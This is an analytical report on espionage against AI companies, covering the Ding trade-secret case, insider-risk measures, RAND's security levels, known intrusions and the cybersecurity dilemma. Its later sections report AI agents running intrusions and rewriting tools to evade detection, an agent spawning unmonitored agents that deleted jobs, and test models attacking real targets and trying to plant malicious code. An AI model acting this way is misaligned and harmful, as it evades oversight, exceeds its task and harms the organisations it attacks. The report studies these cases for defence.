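Chhabria's main concern was timing. Ding had finished uploading the files by spring 2023, but the evidence of his interest in state customers came from the following autumn. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer the earlier intention from the later contacts, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have conceived the whole plan by May 2022. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, after the state contacts had begun. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury that this download was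 a separate theft.

In late June he upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he overturned the seven espionage convictions. He ruled that the evidence could not prove Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

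MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes reasons for the acquittal besides the dates. Chhabria saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. In his view, Ding had at most developed an intention by late 2023 to "make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

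On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He also ordered Ding to pay Google nearly $190,000 and to pay a fine, which Miller gives as $2,500 and Business Today gives as $25,000 (2026, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*).

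The State Department took a more serious view, and on 19 October it announced sanctions on Zhisuan, the company that manages MiraclePlus, and three investment partnerships connected with it. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers anyone who knowingly engages in, supports or benefits from a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens US security or the US economy. As King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* describes that test, it doesn't require a foreign government to have ordered anything. So the sanctions don't add to the evidence of a state link, which the judge had already found too weak.

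Ding was appealing his remaining convictions when the sanctions came, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that prosecutors can also appeal against an acquittal of this kind, but must meet a demanding standard.

### Why the case is weak evidence of state collection

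Even if the espionage convictions had survived, they would not have shown that China ran Ding as a spy. Guilt under the statute depends on what the thief intended or knew. A person could commit economic espionage without ever speaking to an official, by stealing a design in the hope of selling it to a state-owned company. Many people who cited the January verdict as proof of Chinese spying on AI laboratories probably took "espionage" in its ordinary sense.

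The evidence of state involvement was more direct in the case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, than in Ding's, where prosecutors had slides for investors and an application form. In 2017 Xu cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation, using a false name and working through a Chinese university that invited the engineer to give a talk. He then asked for specific technical information about jet engines, but by that time the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu when he travelled to Belgium for a meeting in 2018, and an American jury convicted him in 2021.

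Beijing would also have learned little from the documents of what a government most wants to know about a rival's AI programme. They could help a Chinese company build a better supercomputer, although the experts at the trial disagreed about how much. An intelligence analyst might have used them to estimate how efficiently Google uses its chips, and so how large a model it could train. But the seven categories did not include training plans, safety findings or test results for unreleased models.

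But the acquittal doesn't show that China isn't recruiting people at AI companies. Chhabria decided whether prosecutors had proved one man's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and an intelligence agency would want to know about a threat long before it could be proved to that standard. The prosecutors also weakened their case by how they framed it at trial. They might have come closer to proving it if they had told the jury that the December download was a theft, though the judge's later remarks suggest that he would have doubted that version too.

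China can also benefit from theft that it never ordered. Its talent programmes reward people who bring useful knowledge home, and the officials who run them don't have to ask where it came from. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so the government could in principle have asked Zhisuan for the files later. Commercial theft and state collection are therefore harder to separate in practice than in an American courtroom. The distinction still matters a great deal when judging what Beijing knows, because an engineer takes what will help his start-up, which may be no use to an analyst trying to find out when a rival will finish its next model.

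A source who took only what an analyst needed, and didn't promote himself to investors as Ding did, might never have been prosecuted.

### A recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a company conference room. The engineer, a Saudi national, was arrested on 9 October and lost his job, according to the Associated Press article *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A court may still reject the charge.

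The charge of planting a recorder does not in itself imply that he worked for a government. An engineer might bug a meeting room for a foreign intelligence service, for a competitor, or because of a private grievance. Saudi Arabia has recruited employees of American technology companies before. In 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as its agent, after he looked up information about the kingdom's critics. That makes it reasonable to ask whether something similar happened at OpenAI, but the engineer's nationality doesn't show that it did.

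If the device did record meetings, the recordings could be worth more to a foreign government than everything Ding took. People in a conference room discuss what they plan to train, which results disappointed them and when they hope to release a product. They also disagree, and a government would learn a lot about the company's intentions from those disagreements. Whether the device captured such conversations depends on which room it was in and how long it ran. It also matters how investigators found it, since discovery in a routine sweep, rather than by chance, would suggest that OpenAI's defences were working.

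### The reported approach to Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026, newspapers reported that US intelligence suspected a Chinese spy of getting close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies train their models on. The suspected spy is an executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, who had a personal relationship with Huang. Sources told the Financial Times that US officials believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited the executive, and the New York Times reported that surveillance had revealed information going to China. Ma (2026) summarises the reports in *The Pentagon is reportedly ramping up economic warfare and espionage*.

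This account is what officials believe, as relayed by unnamed sources, and none of it is a court's finding. Nvidia's board said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised. The board set up an inquiry under independent directors with an outside lawyer, and said Huang supported the inquiry.

The board's statement and the officials' suspicions could both be true. A friend might pass on a chief executive's travel plans, his opinion of export controls or his impression of a White House meeting without seeing a confidential document, and Huang could have been a source without knowing it.

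It is therefore hard to estimate what Beijing might have learned, but the choice of target would make sense. Nvidia's chief executive knows how many chips American companies are ordering and when they expect delivery. A government with that information could predict large training runs months before a satellite photographed the data center. The chief executive also knows what Nvidia plans to sell in two years, and he talks to the people in Washington who decide what it may sell to China.

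If there was an operation, its purpose may have been to maintain the supply of chips as much as to collect secrets. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's chips over two years. In 2025 the US government investigated whether the company had helped smuggle restricted chips into China, which Megaspeed denies.

American surveillance apparently detected this case, whereas Google detected Ding's. Companies can monitor files and doors, but few would investigate their chief executive's acquaintances, and they have no power to intercept a foreign agent's communications.

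### What governments are reported to be doing

Two weeks after the Nvidia reports, PTI's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) described a wider Chinese campaign. It relays a report that the Ministry of State Security set up a working group on advanced AI chips, led by the ministry's chief, Chen Yixin. The group's tasks reportedly include helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips and collecting intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains. Chen has repeatedly called fighting Western technology restrictions an important responsibility of his agency, so the report is at least consistent with his public statements.

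If it is accurate, the ministry spends much of its spying effort on getting hardware. That would make sense, since Chinese companies can read American research papers and question American chatbots but can't easily buy the best chips. We can learn little from it about whether the ministry also has sources inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The United States has been more open about its intentions. In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said on the record that the country was expanding its espionage against China by targeting companies in sensitive fields, including AI, chips and biotechnology. He didn't say how the agency would target them, so the methods could include network intrusion as well as recruitment.

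In October the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was planning to send out officers under "nonofficial cover" posing as business executives. Most American intelligence officers abroad pretend to be diplomats, which protects them from prosecution if the host country catches them. An officer posing as an executive has no such protection but can meet engineers and investors whom no diplomat could approach without attracting attention. The Pentagon said that the report was untrue and that the paper's sources were either badly misinformed or misleading it. (It gave the same answer to Politico about a reported office for sabotaging foreign technology.)

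Recruiting people in China is difficult. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned as many as 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. Leading Chinese AI researchers are also under pressure not to travel to the United States, where an American officer could most safely meet them. This difficulty gives an agency a reason besides speed to hack a laboratory's network rather than recruit its staff.

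The reported Pentagon plan could have consequences even if the denial is true, because Chinese security officials read the American press. In 2023 Beijing police raided the office of the Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five of its Chinese staff. Foreign executives in China now have one more reason to expect similar treatment. Some will stay away from China, and the two countries will lose a little more of the ordinary contact that lets each learn about the other without spying.

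### Guarding against employees

American AI companies have responded by hiring people from the intelligence services. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into their defences. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. It has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separates the meeting rooms open to visitors from the rest. Meta keeps its main AI research group in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

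Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs, watching its own employees for signs of trouble. It says it vets staff strictly, limits what each person can see, and monitors for insider threats. In filings before its November 2026 IPO, it told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors might put pressure on employees after they join. Vetting at hiring doesn't protect against this, because someone who was honest when they joined may later have a debt, a grievance, or a relative in a country whose government could threaten them.

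These measures would probably have made Ding's theft harder, but Google already had many of them. It had guards, cameras and badge readers. It restricted sensitive files to employees who needed them for their work, including Ding. Its staff and automated tools regularly checked access records for suspicious patterns. He still copied documents for nearly a year and had a colleague fake his presence at the office. An AI company's security depends partly on someone reading the logs and questioning suspicious activity early enough, which is hard to ensure by spending more money.

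Companies also know less than the government about who is trying to recruit their staff. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Military investigators say they are helping companies defend themselves. But some executives complain that the help is one-sided (DiMolfetta 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*). Agencies have reason to withhold warnings, since telling a company about one employee can expose the source of the information.

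Security measures such as closed rooms and monitoring, which make it harder for an engineer to carry test results to a foreign government, also make it harder to carry them to a regulator or a journalist. If the United States and China ever reached an agreement on AI that relied on whistleblowers, both would have to find a way to protect them from the insider-risk teams that companies are now building. The top level of RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights is meant to keep out the most capable states, and a company that aimed for it would leave very few people free to talk.

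### Who falls under suspicion

The most serious objection to this effort is that it casts suspicion on people because of where they or their parents were born. At a hearing of the House select committee on China in June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign that combined hacking, human sources, academic collaboration and investment. Other witnesses and lawmakers agreed that Beijing's theft was a problem but warned that treating students and researchers of Chinese descent as suspects would itself weaken US security. John Yang, who leads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

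In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage. Prosecutors went on to charge a number of academics with failing to disclose links to China, and several of those cases collapsed. In January 2022 they dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. The department closed the programme a month later and acknowledged that the programme had created a perception of bias, although its own review found no sign that bias had driven any prosecution. In a survey that Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72% of the Chinese-origin academics who responded said they did not feel safe as researchers in the United States.

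The Ding case revived the argument. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if another country had been involved, according to Law360. He later rejected the defence's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

The case of another Google engineer partly supports his suspicion. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before he left to found a company, which Uber then bought. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but Donald Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. The Justice Department therefore does prosecute theft from Google when no foreign country is involved, and charging Ding with theft was not unusual. Because of the link to China, prosecutors also charged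 him with seven counts of espionage, which could have more than doubled his maximum sentence and which the evidence did not support.

Security officials can reasonably reply that China's intelligence services approach people of Chinese origin more than others, because a shared language makes the approach easier and the services can threaten relatives in China. It would be odd for a company to ignore that, but ancestry is still a poor guide to who will steal secrets. A rule that singled out Chinese researchers would have missed the OpenAI engineer. The former Twitter employee who worked for Saudi Arabia was a citizen of the United States and Lebanon, so looking for Saudis would have missed him.

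Such a rule would also harm American laboratories. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about 38% of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. If these researchers find the suspicion intolerable and leave, many will join Chinese laboratories and legally take what they know with them. Companies can avoid some of this by deciding whom to watch based on what people have access to and what they do with it. In Ding's case, the useful signs were that he was uploading files to a private account and working for two other companies without telling Google. An investigator could have spotted either without knowing where he came from.

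## Breaking into an AI company's networks

A government that can't recruit an employee can try to take over an employee's account on the company's network instead, which would let it read much of what that employee can read. How much access it needs depends on its aim, and it needs little if it only wants to know how far a rival has progressed.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions go through four stages, although the details vary a lot.

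An intruder first has to get in, perhaps by tricking someone out of a password, finding an exposed one, going through a supplier, or using a flaw in internet-facing software. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), based on consultations with 20 experts, lists 44 ways of getting at an AI company's research secrets, some of them physical or human. The experts thought that even amateurs could manage several of these, such as using exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because these methods depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

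The intruder then sets up a way to get back in, since the company may change the password or replace the machine. Lasting access matters more to a spy than to most criminals, who can leave after one successful theft.

In the third stage, the intruder moves from the first machine to more valuable systems. An intruder who has fooled a recruiter starts with the recruiter's permissions and needs broader ones to reach the researchers' files or the machines that train models. A careful company has many chances to notice this. Finally, the intruder copies the data out, preferably in a way that looks like ordinary traffic.

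### What an intruder could read

A government would probably learn most about a company's intentions from staff messages, for the same reasons that it would from a recording of the company's meetings. Internal test results show how capable an unreleased model is and whether it did anything alarming. Training logs, which record a model's progress during training, show how big a run is, how often it crashes and roughly when it will finish.

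Code reveals research methods, including unpublished ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A company that stole a year's worth of methods could therefore train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power. It would still need the chips and engineers to use them. A government that only wants to assess its rival needs neither, because it can learn about the rival from methods it can't copy.

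Stolen weights give a thief one finished model that can be run immediately, but a good method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

### A terabyte and five megabytes

An AI model takes far longer to copy than an internal document. Suppose a hypothetical model has one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. It takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and an intruder copying it at 100 megabits a second would need 80,000 seconds, about 22 hours. An internal test report of five megabytes is 40 million bits and would take 0.4 seconds. The model would take 200,000 times as long as the report at any connection speed.

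Suppose the company now limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold its weights to one megabit a second. Copying the model would take about 93 days, long enough that someone should notice. At the same speed, the report would take 40 seconds. It probably isn't on those machines anyway, because the people who have to read it before a launch will have it in their email or in a shared folder.

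ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists ten controls that Anthropic uses to protect its model weights, including a cap on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to them. These two controls do little to protect a test report in someone's inbox. Others on the list, such as physical security keys, dividing the network into separate parts and central monitoring, can also protect documents if the company applies them to the systems where staff keep documents.

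Learning how much progress a rival has made takes far less access than stealing its model, and defences designed to protect model weights work less well against spying on progress.

An intruder who only reads files is also harder to notice. Anthropic's report describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster holding very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. The deletions led Anthropic to discover the agents, which might have gone unnoticed if they had only read files.

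The easy route has drawbacks, though. Finding the right five megabytes among millions of files can take weeks. The report may be out of date or wrong, and it may even be bait. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list planting false information to trace leaks as a measure for companies that face state spies. A government that has only a report can't measure the model for itself, so it has to trust the report or find enough other documents to check it against.

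### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for how well a company protects its weights comes from RAND, an American research institute that has long worked on national security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out five levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. The staff and budget figures describe what one operation by such an attacker might involve.

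| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
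| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

An insider has far less money and skill than a criminal gang but starts with access. RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same.

The gap between levels 3 and 4 matters most for spying between governments. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. An AI laboratory wouldn't have to be one of Beijing's highest priorities to face such an operation, though it very likely is one.

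Level 5 is still partly an aspiration. RAND defines it only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which tries to turn that definition into requirements for data centres, is only in its first revision. Some companies may have had trouble meeting even Level 2, which requires them to keep their weights on servers and off laptops. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops.

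Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five levels to research methods, which are harder to protect because they exist in code, messages, documents and people's heads. Someone can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation. At level 4, a company would ban wireless internet from buildings where staff work on these methods, restrict foreign travel and require staff to report their relationships. At level 5, staff could not do this work from home, and some might live on site. The experts mostly agreed that these measures would be costly but disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify them. Experts from intelligence tended to think soundproof and shielded rooms were essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it.

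A company can choose different security levels for different secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. A foreign government could learn a great deal about that company without trying to breach its best defences. Test results and training schedules are neither weights nor methods, so they don't clearly belong on either scale. The rules for protecting methods would help protect them, but a company could meet the standard for weights and still guard this information poorly.

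### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both stand at or just below level 3 (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper they were "not even fully" at level 3, well below what they would need against China.

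Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments. It said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since an outsider can't see most of what a security team does. But an outside rating can err in either direction, and Anthropic doesn't say that it can keep out capable states. When it introduced stronger protection with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic described the measures as protecting weights against non-state attackers. Its August 2026 risk report still covers criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and puts two groups out of scope: sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days. The report adds that no leading developer can stop these attackers. (Anthropic calls this standard "ASL-3",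 on a scale of its own. It happens to cover roughly the same outside attackers as RAND's level 3.)

Anthropic has also become more careful about what it promises. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety rules, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to an unofficial copy of the announcement at learn-anthropic.pages.dev, one reason was RAND's judgement that strong protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security agencies.

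OpenAI's commitments are harder to place on RAND's scale because the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lists kinds of security controls without specifying which attackers they must stop. The framework requires stronger security for models with "High" capability, and says the company will halt development of a "Critical" model until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is easier to compare because it uses RAND's levels. It recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research.

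None of the three companies can reach level 4 without working more slowly. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to disconnect systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive material. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require them to do more.

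AI companies' secrets are also becoming more valuable. Two days before the Financial Times story, the National Security Agency warned that the companies' undisclosed discoveries posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A written account of such a discovery might be no bigger than the test report in the example, so a cap designed to stop someone copying a terabyte wouldn't protect it.

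### Known intrusions at AI companies

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) says the hacker is not believed to have reached training data, algorithms, results or customer data. In April 2023 OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach but not the public, who learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. According to the newspaper, executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

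That list of what the hacker missed is reassuring about theft, but much less so about a rival's ability to assess OpenAI's plans. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to learn those plans might have chosen access to the forum over access to the algorithms.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at its data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody had taken weights or customer data or breached its core networks. Nothing suggests that the contractors worked for a government, but a government with the same key could have spent those two weeks measuring the abilities of a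 model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, without needing the weights.

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They are closer to RAND's level 2 or 3 attacker than to an intelligence agency, though breaking into a company is much easier than reaching its model weights. Two months earlier, OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

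### Intrusions run by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations that September, and had succeeded with several. The group used Anthropic's ordinary public service and disguised what it was doing, rather than breaking into Anthropic itself. The targets included major technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. Anthropic didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any was an AI developer.

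Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model was unreliable and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

Ten months later, the method had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from state services to individuals, according to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). People still chose the targets and reviewed what the models stole. One group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It was probably Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. When security software detected the group's tools, AI agents kept rewriting them until they were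 no longer detected.

The same group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. A government could study an AI company in much the same way.

RAND describes the level 4 attacker as equivalent to 100 specialists working for a year. If AI agents do most of that work, a far smaller team can mount such an operation, and more governments can afford one. AI also makes attacks faster. In one criminal case that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a company that checked its security logs the next morning would be too late to stop them.

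Attackers who use an American company's model risk being detected by that company. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly so that it can recognise a campaign spread over many harmless-looking requests. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model that an attacker has downloaded, as Frank Teruel of the security firm Arkose Labs told Axios, and such models lag only a few months behind. A careful intelligence agency would presumably use one, so the cases Anthropic catches may overrepresent careless attackers.

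AI also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an intrusion. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat an operation's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it, since an individual can now do what recently took a skilled team. An AI company that finds a sophisticated intrusion in its network may blame a rival government when the culprit is a criminal.

A government that uses AI agents for hacking may also lose control of the operation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking test 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten of the runs the models took action against real targets, and one tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. An agent told only to collect test results from a laboratory might do something its operators never ordered, and the laboratory would see only what the agent did.

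### Chinese companies and the value of silence

In January 2025 the security firm Wiz discovered the best-known security failure at a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chat histories, along with secret keys, open to the internet, so anyone could read it without breaking in. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. The same week that Wiz found the database, DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". Chinese state media reported that the attacks came from American internet addresses. This is weak evidence about who was responsible, because attackers often work through other people's computers.

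China has accused American agencies of breaking into other organisations. In December 2024 its national cyber emergency centre said it suspected a US intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from a materials research institute and a large technology company. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged National Security Agency employees on a wanted list over attacks around the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the same agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. Beijing has political reasons to publicise such claims, and outsiders usually can't check them.

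An older American operation is better documented. Drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in March 2014 that the National Security Agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The agency had been reading Huawei executives' communications years before these reports. Without Snowden's leak, the public might still not know about the operation, so a lack of similar reports about DeepSeek or Alibaba wouldn't show that American agencies haven't spied on them.

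How much silence should count depends on how likely an intrusion is to become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a government has got into a particular laboratory. If only one successful intrusion in ten ever becomes public, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 47%, which is hardly a change. If eight in ten become public, silence should lower it to about 17%. (These numbers are also only illustrations.)

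The true figure is probably nearer to one in ten for intruders who quietly read documents. The victim has to notice the intruder, and then someone has to decide to tell the public, which OpenAI chose not to do in 2023. Stolen weights are more likely to come to light, because a large transfer can set off an alarm and the thief may eventually use the model where others can recognise it. American companies also face more inquisitive journalists than Chinese ones do, and publicly traded American companies have to disclose serious breaches. The absence of reports that American weights have been stolen is therefore some evidence that nobody has taken them, but the absence of reports that a foreign government has been reading a laboratory's messages, in either country, is very weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

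## Why an intrusion to gather intelligence looks like preparation for sabotage

A laboratory that notices an intruder has to guess the intruder's purpose. A spy who wants to know how good the next model is may break in through the same flaw and open the same files as a saboteur who is learning how to wreck its training. Long before computer networks existed, political scientists explained why governments tend to expect the worst when a rival's intentions are unclear.

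### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A state that can't be sure its neighbours will leave it alone builds up its power to protect itself. The neighbours then feel less safe and do the same, which can bring both sides close to a war that neither wanted.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted relations between states with ordinary life, where people can often make themselves safer without alarming anyone. Bars on the windows, for example, worry only burglars. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that strong could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whether or not Britain intended to.

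Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell preparations for the two apart. He called this case "doubly dangerous" and thought that Europe before 1914 came close to it. When the preparations look different, a peaceful state can protect itself without threatening others, for example by building fortresses, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by acquiring offensive weapons.

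It is often hard to tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Governments therefore look for evidence that only one purpose would explain. Jervis noted that a new transport link alarms a neighbour more if it has no commercial value, because then only an army would want it.

### Buchanan's argument and its critics

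Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (a 2017 book and a short article summarising it) applies this reasoning to computer networks. A state that wants to be able to attack a network has to get into it early, but a state that only wants to defend itself also gains by breaking into other people's networks. A state that finds an intruder can't tell which purpose the intruder has, so it fears the worst. In *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), three scholars questioned parts of this argument and Buchanan answered them.

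Attackers have reason to enter a system before a conflict begins. Unlike a missile, which a country can build and test at home, code meant to damage a particular system has to suit that system, and the attacker usually learns how it works by getting inside. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017) gives the example of Nitro Zeus, an American plan for a conflict with Iran if nuclear diplomacy failed. American hackers got into Iran's financial, transport and air-defence systems while American diplomats were still trying to avoid a war. If Iran had found the hackers, it would have had trouble believing that the United States hoped never to use the access.

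Some attacks don't require breaking into the target's network in advance. In October 2016 someone used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and other household devices, to flood an internet company with traffic and disrupt thousands of its customers. But such attacks rarely do lasting harm (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020, *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*). Flooding an AI company's website couldn't ruin a training run.

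Rebecca Slayton, one of the reviewers, made a better objection. She argued that an intruder who waits is more likely to be caught, and that the target may change its systems at any moment and make the attack code useless, perhaps without knowing it was there. AI companies often replace their chips and rewrite their software, so a map of a training system might be worthless within months. That reduces the value of breaking in years before an attack. A saboteur who wants to stay ready also has to keep coming back, which gives the company more chances to find the intruder and become alarmed.

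Some intrusions are meant to protect the intruder's own networks. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency broke into computers that Chinese hackers were using to carry out intrusions. It learned whom they had hacked, whom they planned to target next and what tools they used, which helped it protect American networks. China would have had no way of knowing that the agency's purpose was defensive.

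Slayton objected that states usually break into networks for reasons other than protecting their own. Chinese industrial spies want to make money for Chinese companies, and the United States and Israel broke into Iran's enrichment plant to delay an Iranian bomb. In such cases the intruder means harm, so the target's alarm is not a misunderstanding. This objection limits Buchanan's argument but doesn't refute it. A government that reads a rival laboratory's test results to avoid being taken by surprise is acting defensively in the broad sense, even if it isn't protecting its own networks, but one that steals the model to catch up is not.

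Buchanan's most important and most disputed claim is that the target can't tell what the intruder intends. *Shades of Cyber Grey* makes a weaker claim, that defenders can't always tell espionage from preparation for sabotage. This is easier to support, because sometimes they can. Two reviewers thought Buchanan had, if anything, understated the uncertainty. Kello complained that he gave too little attention to intruders who don't work for any state. Nina Kollars agreed, but drew the more hopeful conclusion that a government may decide not to retaliate if it isn't sure a rival state is behind an intrusion.

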